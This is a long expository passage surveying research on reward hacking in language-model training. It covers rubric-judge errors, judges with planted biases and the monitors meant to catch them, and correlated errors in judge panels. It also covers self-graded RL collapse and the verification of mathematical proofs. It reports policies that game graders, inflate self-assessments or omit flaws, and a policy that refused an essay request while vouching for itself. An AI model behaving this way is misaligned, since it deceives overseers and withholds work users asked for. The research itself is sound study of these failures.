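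The exploitation rate can also rise because real gains become rarer, so it needs to be read alongside the panel's score. In the medical run with the weak judge, that score rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the proxy reward kept rising. The policy's HealthBench score, graded by GPT-4.1, rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7%. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score reached 31.9% at step 350 and stayed close to that. Each configuration had only one training run.

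### Three ways of misreading a criterion

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs and had language models describe and classify the cause of each. Nearly all fell into three types, which were about equally common. The table illustrates these types using the bicarbonate question.

| Mistake | Share | How it could occur on the bicarbonate question |
|---|---|---|
| Crediting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The answer shows the calculation but never gives the reduced dose, and the judge credits the criterion that requires both |
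| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | The answer recommends 150 without a reason, and the judge infers that the writer knew the risk of rapid correction |
| Matching the topic instead of the claim | 29.4% | The answer advises "cautious use of bicarbonate", and the judge accepts this as a recommendation of about 150 |

In the worked rubric, a single mistake of the first type would raise the reward for the risky answer from 0.38 to 0.51.

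The weak judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types of error were almost the same for both judges and barely changed during training. These exploitable errors reward vague or incomplete versions of a good answer, so they are harder to spot in a sample of outputs than an odd trigger such as "python" in the arithmetic experiments.

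### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Running three frontier models on every criterion is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked for a signal that needs no judge, and found one in how differently the policy writes when it can see the rubric. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions and sampled ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculated how probable the policy found each of these answers with and without the rubric:

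Δ = average of [log p(answer | prompt) − log p(answer | prompt, rubric)]

where both logarithms are averages per token (a word or piece of a word). If a token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.25 without it, it contributes −0.69. A value near zero means that the policy already writes, without help, much as it would if it could read the criteria. The negative of Δ is an estimate of the KL divergence between the two ways of answering.

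In all four runs, Δ correlated closely with the panel's score (0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it. Under the weak judge, Δ peaked in the middle of training, while the proxy reward was highest at or near the end and so gave no reason to stop earlier.

The measure works only if the answers written with the rubric are good and stay good, which the panel confirmed for the weak-judge runs. In medicine, those answers scored between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout. Even the untrained model scored 0.75 when it could read the rubric, about twice the best score reached through training without it.

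Rezaei and colleagues turned this difference into a training method that uses no judge. The policy answers without seeing the rubric, a frozen copy of the starting model sees it, and training moves the policy's probabilities for each token towards the copy's. Averaged over four models, scores rose by 6.1 points on medical tests and 4.9 on science tests, compared with 5.9 and 4.5 for ordinary rubric training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Ordinary rubric training with a stronger judge sometimes did better than this method. Removing the judge keeps its errors out of training, but the policy still learns to satisfy the rubric, even when the rubric omits something important.

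### When the rubric omits what matters

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer if no criterion covers what is wrong with it. To separate this failure from judge error, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the base model's answers to 500 prompts with those of the medical policy trained with the strong judge. The same three panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when they did not.

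The judges without rubrics also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Base model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The size of the gap probably depended in part on the judges' instructions, which were to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that is fully accurate. The policy's answers had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. As the policy met more criteria on a given prompt, its answers tended to contain more claims and more wrong claims, but the share of claims that were wrong hardly changed. The lower mark for correctness therefore seems to come more from longer answers than from less reliable claims. A false claim may still harm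 a patient even if the rest of the answer is accurate.

A better judge reduced the damage. In ratings by GPT-5.4 alone, training with the weak judge lowered overall quality by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science, compared with 0.95 and 0.31 for the strong judge. But even in science, the policy trained with the strong judge won only 37.6% of comparisons with the model it started from. The panel could apply the rubrics and still preferred the longer answers, so applying the same criteria more accurately would not remove the rest of the loss.

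The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly reward including things. Mahmoud and colleagues classified nearly 13,000 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% went to criteria against errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of criteria met against errors or unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The share of safety disclaimers met, which a policy can earn with a stock sentence, rose from 25.6% to 60.4%.

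On HealthBench, where 22.5% of the rubric weight is on criteria that guard against errors and unwanted content, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. This fits the explanation, but the two sets of prompts also differ in other ways, and nobody has yet tested the explanation by varying that share within one set.

Adding more negative criteria may be difficult. Gunjal and colleagues had included "pitfall" criteria for likely mistakes, and removing them left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. They suggest that a model writing a rubric has difficulty predicting which mistakes another model will make. Even an expert who can list the facts that belong in an answer about bicarbonate cannot list every possible mistake.

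### Changing the criteria during training

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make fixed rubrics harder to exploit by removing a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. They graded all 16 answers to a prompt with the same reduced rubric so that the scores remained comparable.

If each criterion drops out with probability *f*, an answer's average lead over its group shrinks by the factor 1 − *f*, but dividing by the standard deviation largely undoes this. The remaining effect is noise, whose variance is *f*(1 − *f*) times the sum of the squared contributions of the criteria to the lead. With *f* at 50%, a lead of 1 has a variance of 0.25 if it comes from a single criterion and 0.025 if it comes from ten equal criteria. Dropout should therefore slow the learning of tricks that satisfy one criterion more than it slows broad improvement, though Yang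 and colleagues offer this only as an intuition.

Researchers trained newer Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference judge. Without dropout of grading criteria, the 8-billion-parameter model's reference score on the hard part of HealthBench peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its score from the training judge rose to 72%. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists. Between steps 400 and 600, the reference score averaged 28.2%, compared with 30.1% when dropout removed half the criteria. On science questions, the reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with it.

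The peaks were about equally high with and without dropout, so a developer who uses a reference judge to stop training at the peak gains little from dropout. Dropout also works only with the criteria a rubric already has. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead aims to repair defects in the rubrics before training.

### Judges with a planted bias

Real judges have many biases, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues therefore added one bias at a time in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026). An ordinary rubric judge gave each answer a clean score, and a second judge added 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature. The features were particular words, a warm closing phrase, self-praise, and a rigid three-part format. The policy, Qwen3-4B, was trained on either HealthBench or VerInstruct, a set of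 instruction-following tasks.

They dated the start of hacking to the step when the bonus had clearly raised the average reward and the feature had become common among top-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

| Task | Bias | Start of hacking (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm closing | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
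| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 301 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The policy never exploited the format bias on HealthBench or the warm closing on VerInstruct, probably because answers with these features were rare there to begin with.

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was among successful and unsuccessful answers in the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means that it occurred more often in successful ones. Within each task, hacking started earlier when the ratio was higher. This resembles the conditional advantage in the arithmetic experiments, where a phrase that accompanied right answers spread along with them. Six runs are few, but the result suggests that a bias towards features of good answers is the most urgent to fix. Hacking with particular words on HealthBench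 also began earlier when the bonus was larger, at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0 compared with step 133 with a bonus of 0.3.

Once a policy had found a bias, the share of responses with the corresponding feature usually rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The three-part format spread more slowly. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the three-part format only 66% of the time and each of the others at least 95% of the time.

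Self-praise, the bias that the policy took longest to find, did the most damage. Training with the clean judge raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the biased judges, the score after training was 43.2 for the warm closing, 44.4 for the particular words and 36.1 for self-praise.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether automated audits could detect the hacking from training logs. The auditors had access to prompts, answers, rubrics and the combined score, but not the clean score or the bonus. A simple monitor that read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps missed the hacking in all three HealthBench runs, even with access to the score. A warm closing looks harmless in any single answer. An agent that could choose which steps to compare and run its own statistics detected all six cases and dated them to within 20 steps on average, for about five cents per run. Every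 run contained hacking, so the test does not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a run without it.

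## A policy that misled both its judge and the reference judge

In the rubric experiments, a panel of stronger models exposed reward hacking because its scores fell while the training judge's rose. This test works only if the reference judge does not make the same mistakes as the training judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes policies that earned high scores from both the training judge and the reference judge without doing what users had asked.

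The researchers, from Meta and Yale, used the same design as the gold-model experiments of 2022, with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge:

1. The reference judge reasoned about answers to ordinary requests and gave each a whole-number score from 0 to 9, which produced about 164,000 training examples.
2. Smaller judges, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to predict these scores. Some gave a score at once. Others reasoned first, and learned to do so by imitating the reference judge's written reasoning.
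3. Policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters trained against one of the smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps. At intervals, the reference judge scored their answers to 1,000 new requests.

When the training judge answered immediately, every policy eventually exploited it. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, while their scores from the reference judge fell sharply. A larger training judge delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it, and neither did a penalty on KL divergence.

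With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reference score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. A developer who saw only the two scores would have concluded that reasoning had solved the problem.

Liu and colleagues then read the outputs of one of these policies, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge. In the 100 or more outputs they inspected, the policy refused the task and vouched for its own response. When one user asked for a short essay on habits that lead to success, the policy declined to write it, and the reference judge gave the refusal a 9. The judges' instructions already warned against manipulative answers, because pilot runs had produced some. The researchers added warnings about this pattern, but the reference judge still missed it.

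The same policy did well on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which another model, here GPT-4.1, compares each answer with a competitor's. It scored 89.6%, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on a set of hard prompts. A Llama policy trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, again by misleading GPT-4.1. Policies that started from the two Qwen models scored lower. GPT-4.1 was not used in training, but it comes from the same company as the reference judge, so it was not a fully independent check.

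### Why the reference score kept rising

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how closely each judge agreed with the reference judge on a fixed set of answers. On their scale, 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Training judge | Agreement | Reference score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, answers at once | 87.8 | Fell |
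| Same size, also given rubrics written by the reference judge | 89.7 | Fell |
| 4 billion, reasons, never saw the reference's reasoning | 85.1 | Fell |
| 8 billion, reasons, never saw the reference's reasoning | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4 billion, reasons, imitated the reference's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8 billion, reasons, imitated the reference's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Agreement with the reference judge did not predict how training turned out. The two 4-billion-parameter judges were less than one point apart, yet training with them ended in opposite ways. The difference between them was that only one had learned from the reference's reasoning. The length of the judge's own reasoning mattered too. Policies trained with a judge that wrote about 43 tokens per verdict lost more of their reference score than those whose judge wrote about 200, and policies whose judge wrote nearly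 1,000 did best on average.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge needs access to the reference's reasoning to be effective. "Effective" here means that the resulting policies score highly with the reference, but the outputs show that a high score can mean little. One plausible explanation is that a judge that copies the reference's reasoning also copies its weaknesses, so the reference is misled by the same outputs. Another is that reasoning judges resist simple tricks, so training continues until the policy finds one that works on strong judges in general. The GPT-4.1 result fits the second explanation better, since no judge in the experiment had imitated GPT-4.1, but the experiments do not separate the two.

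A high reference score is weak evidence when the two judges share blind spots. Suppose half of the answers the training judge accepts are good, and the reference judge accepts 90% of those. If the reference judge accepts only 10% of the bad ones, an answer that both judges accept has a 90% chance of being good. If it shares the training judge's blind spots and accepts 80% of the bad ones, that chance is only 53%.

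### How much a panel adds

An obvious remedy is to use several judges from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much such a panel adds. Nine models from seven families answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer.

For each judge, Kohli recorded an error as 1 and a correct verdict as 0, then calculated the correlation between every pair of judges. If *k* judges have errors with variance *v* and an average correlation of *φ*, the variance of their average error is *v*(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)/*k*. With *n* independent judges it would be *v*/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

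n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9/4.13, or 2.18, independent ones. Doubling the panel to 18 at the same correlation would raise this only to 2.35, and no panel, however large, could exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. A panel of three, like the one in the rubric study, would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent judges at that correlation.

Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote, but the panel reached 72.0%, and its best member alone scored 71.8%. On two similar data sets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, although identifying the best judge requires knowing some correct answers. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

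Some of this correlation could arise because certain questions are hard for everyone. Kohli allowed for this by grouping questions by how much people disagreed about them, but this explained only 6.8% of the gap in accuracy. Even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 judges. The result also held on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers and the panel was worth 1.99 judges. Asking the judges to reason before answering the original questions made their errors more alike.

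Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Two judges from the same family made only slightly more similar errors than two from different families, and the most similar errors came from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60. Cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap. Gupta and Joshi found no study that had tested such methods inside reinforcement learning.

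The effective number of independent judges depends on the judges and the task. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. The dependence was stronger among the accurate frontier models, including those from different providers. In up to 28% of comparisons between systems, one system looked significantly better only if the analysis ignored the judges' shared errors.

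Both studies used fixed sets of items. The overlap is likely to matter more in training, because some answers that exploit one judge will also mislead the others.

### Stronger models make more similar mistakes

Comparing models of different strength requires a measure that allows for agreement by chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore start from

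similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models agree in this sense on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The full measure also accounts for whether two models choose the *same* wrong option and how much probability they give it.

Nine judges marked the free-text answers of 39 models to difficult exam questions without an answer key. Similarity and accuracy were measured on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. Each judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges. With accuracy controlled for, it ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and remained significant for every judge. In one case, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's,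 although the small Qwen model was right on 41% of the multiple-choice questions and the Llama model on 51%.

Across 130 models, similarity rose with accuracy, even though Goel and colleagues compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Harder questions explained little of the trend. If the trend continues, developers will find it harder to assemble an independent panel as they come to rely more on such panels. However, the evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, and the correlation with judges' marks does not prove that similarity causes the higher marks.

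### A policy that grades itself

The grader and the policy share the most blind spots when they are the same model. Some developers train this way because it doesn't require an answer key. In the most common version, the policy answers a question several times, and each answer that matches the most frequent one earns a reward of 1. Other versions reward the policy's confidence, such as the probability it assigned to its own words.

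He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show what such rewards do. Let *p* be the probability of the majority answer and *β* the strength of the KL penalty. If the majority answer stays fixed, the policy that best balances reward against penalty gives it the probability

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Each full round of training multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), whether or not it is right. If *β* = 1 and a wrong answer starts at 40% and the right one at 35%, then after three full rounds the wrong answer has 93% and the right one 4%. A real training step covers only part of a round, but it shifts the odds in the same direction. He and colleagues tracked four problems on which the majority answer's share rose from 7–15% to more than 98% in 50 steps. In another test, they rewarded a model's confidence on 25 problems,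 one at a time. The correctness of its preferred answer changed on only three of them.

The rewards can still be fairly accurate at first. According to Gupta and Joshi, at the start of one majority-vote run only 37% of the majority answers were right, yet 92% of the rewards matched those of an exact check. This happens because wrong answers vary. If two of eight answers share a mistake and the other six each contain a different one, the vote wrongly rewards two answers and correctly rejects six. As the policy converges on the majority answer, all eight answers share the mistake and all eight rewards are wrong.

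He et al. trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 17,000 maths problems. At first, training with majority voting matched or beat training with the answer key on three competition tests. Then the test scores fell while the proxy reward kept rising. In one such run reported by Gupta and Joshi, the share of rewards that were correct fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps.

The researchers tried five self-generated rewards and varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of answers per question. Nearly all the runs eventually got worse, and even the most stable combination of settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps. How the runs failed depended on the reward. Multiplying the probabilities of all the words favoured very short answers, while averaging confidence over the words favoured repetition.

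The formula does not fully explain these collapses. It treats each problem separately, so it predicts that the policy will end up giving its original majority answers, many of which are right. But when He and colleagues trained seven models with deliberately unstable settings, the share of correct rewards fell below 1% for every model, after 14 to 195 steps. They suggest that training on many problems shifts the policy's behaviour as a whole, whereas training on a few mostly changes its answers to those few.

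Their experiments with small training sets support this. Over 600 steps, runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs on 512 or more collapsed. Training on the 40 problems of a competition test, without their answers, improved the score on that test and on a harder one. Training on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was almost always wrong still improved scores on other problems, so correct labels cannot explain all of the gain.

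Gupta and Joshi report a larger gain from majority voting on a small set, which raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model from 12.9 to 40.2 on the 2024 problems of a mathematics competition. They warn that the model may have already seen those problems. In another study, random rewards improved the same model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for exact rewards. In a further study, pooled over three models, majority-vote training lost the right answer on 21.6% of problems and gained it on only 0.7%, even though average accuracy stayed flat or rose.

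Self-grading worked better when checking was much easier than solving. He and colleagues gave two Qwen models a puzzle that required combining given numbers to reach a target, and had each model check its own solutions step by step. The share of correct rewards dipped around step 200, then recovered, while the true reward kept rising. The smaller model succeeded only with the right checking prompt, but a version already trained to follow instructions improved with either of the two prompts tested.

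In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, obtaining correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they picked them at random.

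## Grading proofs: trained proof verifiers and machine-checked proofs

Majority votes and answer keys check only a solution's final answer, which can be right when the reasoning is wrong. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, but the same trick wrongly turns 13/35 into 1/5. A policy rewarded for the first answer learns the trick as readily as it would learn a valid method. Proofs often have no final answer to compare. Every attempt to prove that there are infinitely many primes ends with the same conclusion, so a grader has to judge the argument.

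Training on final answers does not teach a model to grade proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained this way still wrote invalid proofs and often accepted other proofs with obvious flaws.

### Graders of single steps

An early remedy was to grade each step of a solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reward model on human labels for individual steps in maths solutions. This kind of grader, called a process reward model, was meant to give the policy feedback on where a solution went wrong and to withhold credit for correct answers reached by faulty reasoning.

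In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of open model that grade solutions step by step. Skywork's graders estimate after each step how likely the solution is to succeed, and the last estimate is the reward. Alibaba's Qwen grader looks for the first wrong step, and the lowest step score is the reward. Rewording a solution hardly changed the scores from either kind. Inserting an unfounded assumption lowered the Qwen grader's score by an average of 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered the larger Skywork grader's score by only 0.15.

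The researchers then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on competition problems, with a step grader as the only source of reward. With the smaller Skywork grader, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while the share of correct final answers never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen grader, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write a single sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step, which contained no mathematical claims for the grader to mark wrong.

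To see what the Skywork grader had rewarded, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score dropped from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy had scored 0.246, so about 43% of the gain from training came from wording. The rest may not reflect better reasoning either, since accuracy barely changed. The earlier test on ordinary solutions had not revealed this weakness, because rewording those solutions made almost no difference to their scores.

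An attack that searched directly for high-scoring text was also a poor predictor of which graders the policy would fool. A 100-token string raised the smaller Skywork grader's score for faulty solutions from 0.24 to 0.95, but the same method failed against the Qwen grader, which the policy later fooled completely. The policy could solve almost none of the training problems, so the graders had few correct solutions to reward. A stronger policy might have done better with these graders.

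### A verifier for whole proofs

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, released in November 2025, DeepSeek trained a verifier to read a whole proof. It collected 17,503 competition problems, had an earlier model write and revise proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a proof with a fatal flaw.

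The verifier learned by reinforcement learning to list a proof's flaws and then give a score. If *s* is the mathematicians' score and *s′* the verifier's, its reward is

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

multiplied by a format reward, which is 1 if the response has the required form and 0 otherwise. This reward has a loophole. When a proof deserves 0, a verifier that gives 0 earns the full reward even if it has missed the real flaw and invented another.

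Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the score. Mathematicians supplied its training data by rating the verifier's analyses. The verifier's reward became

R_V = R_format · R_score · R_meta

where R_meta is the meta-verifier's mark for the analysis. With this reward, the average mark rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held out from training, while the verifier's scores for the proofs were no more accurate than before.

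The proof generator trained against the verifier. When the developers asked an early generator to assess its own proof, it tended to declare the proof correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made it write a self-assessment after each proof and rewarded both parts:

R = R_format · (0.76 · R_Y + 0.24 · R_Z)

R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z measures how accurately the generator scored its own proof. It is R_score, with the verifier's score as the target, multiplied by the meta-verification mark for the self-assessment. The table gives the total when the format is right and that mark is 1.

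| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

Admitting a failed proof earns more than defending it, and repairing the proof earns more still.

### More grading in place of human labels

As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and took mathematicians longer to find. The developers replaced this work with repeated grading:

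1. The verifier analyses each new proof *n* times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a flaw, the meta-verifier assesses the report *m* times. The report counts as valid if most of these assessments confirm it.
3. If at least *k* valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof receives that score as its label.
4. If no analysis reports a valid flaw, the label is 1. The developers discard the remaining proofs or send them to mathematicians.

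This procedure supplied all the labels in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with mathematicians' judgements.

Having a verifier read a proof repeatedly can raise soundness. If the verifier has a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw in one reading, it has a 43% chance of missing the flaw in eight independent readings and about a 0.1% chance of missing it in 64. But if it never recognises a certain kind of flaw, more readings will not help. The procedure then labels the faulty proof as correct, and retraining on that label reinforces the mistake.

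Meta-verification mainly protects completeness, because it removes invented objections to correct proofs. It helps soundness indirectly, by making it safe to take a single objection out of 64 seriously. The self-assessment reward only raises agreement with the verifier, so it encourages accurate reporting only of flaws that the verifier can find. If the generator detects a flaw that the verifier misses, the verifier's score is 1, and the reward is 0.76 for reporting the flaw and 1.00 for omitting it.

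For the hardest problems, the generator started with 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It revised the best of them in light of the reported flaws, and repeated this for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 readings. Mathematicians then graded the highest-scoring proofs:

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
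| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two results are at gold-medal level, and the Putnam score of 118 out of 120 is well above the best human entrant's 90. These results are much stronger evidence than the model's lead over GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems, which DeepSeek's own verifier graded. The proofs of the fully solved problems had all passed 64 readings, and on the other problems the generator usually identified the real flaws in its proofs. This suggests that the verifier was reliable on competition problems even after the generator had trained against it, though 24 problems are too few to measure a low false-positive rate.

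### Rejecting a proof after a single objection

Majority voting, the usual way to combine several readings, works badly for proofs. If each reading has a 30% chance of catching a certain flaw, a majority of nine independent readings will catch it only 10% of the time. Rejecting the proof if any of the nine finds a flaw catches it 96% of the time.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this rule in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*. In their experiments, majority voting gave almost no improvement over a single reading, while the pessimistic rule kept improving as they added readings. Their most efficient version first checks the whole proof, then examines each half closely, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. With three rounds, a proof receives at most seven readings.

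On 1,000 proofs graded by human experts, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini accepted 91.7% of the correct proofs after a single reading and caught about 66% of the faulty ones, a figure inferred from its reported overall score. With the three-round version, it accepted 85.0% of the correct proofs and caught 81.6% of the faulty ones.

The rule also multiplies false alarms. If each reading has a 2% chance of inventing a flaw, nine readings reject 17% of correct proofs. Huang and colleagues therefore examined cases in which the pessimistic method had rejected a proof that the benchmark listed as correct:

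| Grader | Cases examined | Serious error in the proof | Minor error | Unfounded objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

The researchers were judging their own method on small samples, but most of the stronger models' objections were valid, and the human graders had missed some serious errors. Nearly all such rejections by the weak model were unfounded, so the rule suits only graders that rarely report errors that aren't there.

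### What a proof checker settles

A proof checker avoids missed flaws by accepting only proofs written in a formal language. In Lean, the most prominent of these languages in recent AI work, a small program called the kernel checks every step against the rules of logic, even in proofs that no person could read. When Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's model Claude in November 2026, the proof was about 17 million lines of Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the organisation that develops Lean ran the checker and declared full confidence in the proof the next day.

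The kernel is software and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and the kernel accepted it. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, traces this to a missing check for one kind of definition. The proof also passed a week-old version of an independent kernel because of an unrelated bug in that version. The developers fixed Lean's kernel within an hour of receiving a short demonstration of the fault.

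*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean came with four additional kernels by October. Under close human supervision, Claude had written one of them and a proof that the kernel is consistent if standard set theory is.

Even a sound kernel checks only whether a proof establishes the formal statement. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) points out that the kernel does not check whether that statement matches the intended problem. A translator may omit a condition, choose the wrong kind of number, or add an assumption that nothing can satisfy, from which any conclusion follows.

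Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example of a mistranslated theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. A straightforward translation into Lean says this of all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. The translated statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but it still compiles. The mistake would come to light when Lean's kernel rejected every attempted proof. This check would not expose a mistranslation that makes a statement easier to prove.

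Checking the statement can be a large task in itself. Axiom Math's formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. At the time of the Xena post, its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

Automatically translating statements into Lean brings learned components back into the process. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, counted a translation as faithful only if it compiled and two LLM judges from different families agreed that it kept the original meaning. Giving a translation agent feedback from Lean greatly increased the number of statements that compiled, but nearly half of the additional ones failed the judges' check.

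Translators can also repair the errors that a checker should catch. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean step by step. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In one kind of case, a student had multiplied matrices of incompatible sizes. A faithful translation would not compile, so the system kept revising it until it did, which corrected the mistake and meant that Lean's kernel could approve a step the student had not written.

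### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. About 45% came with Lean code, and the rest had proofs only in prose. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports.

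According to Xena, none of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code. This is expected, because a proof that depends on a wrong sign should not pass the kernel. But it is weak evidence for formal checking, because all three withdrawals came from a single mistake, and a mistake placed at random would more likely than not have landed among the 55% without code. How the kernel works is a better reason to trust the formal proofs.

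Having Lean code also did not always mean that Lean had checked a manuscript's main result. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code (13%), the code does not state the main theorem, and OpenAI had not said that it did. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper.

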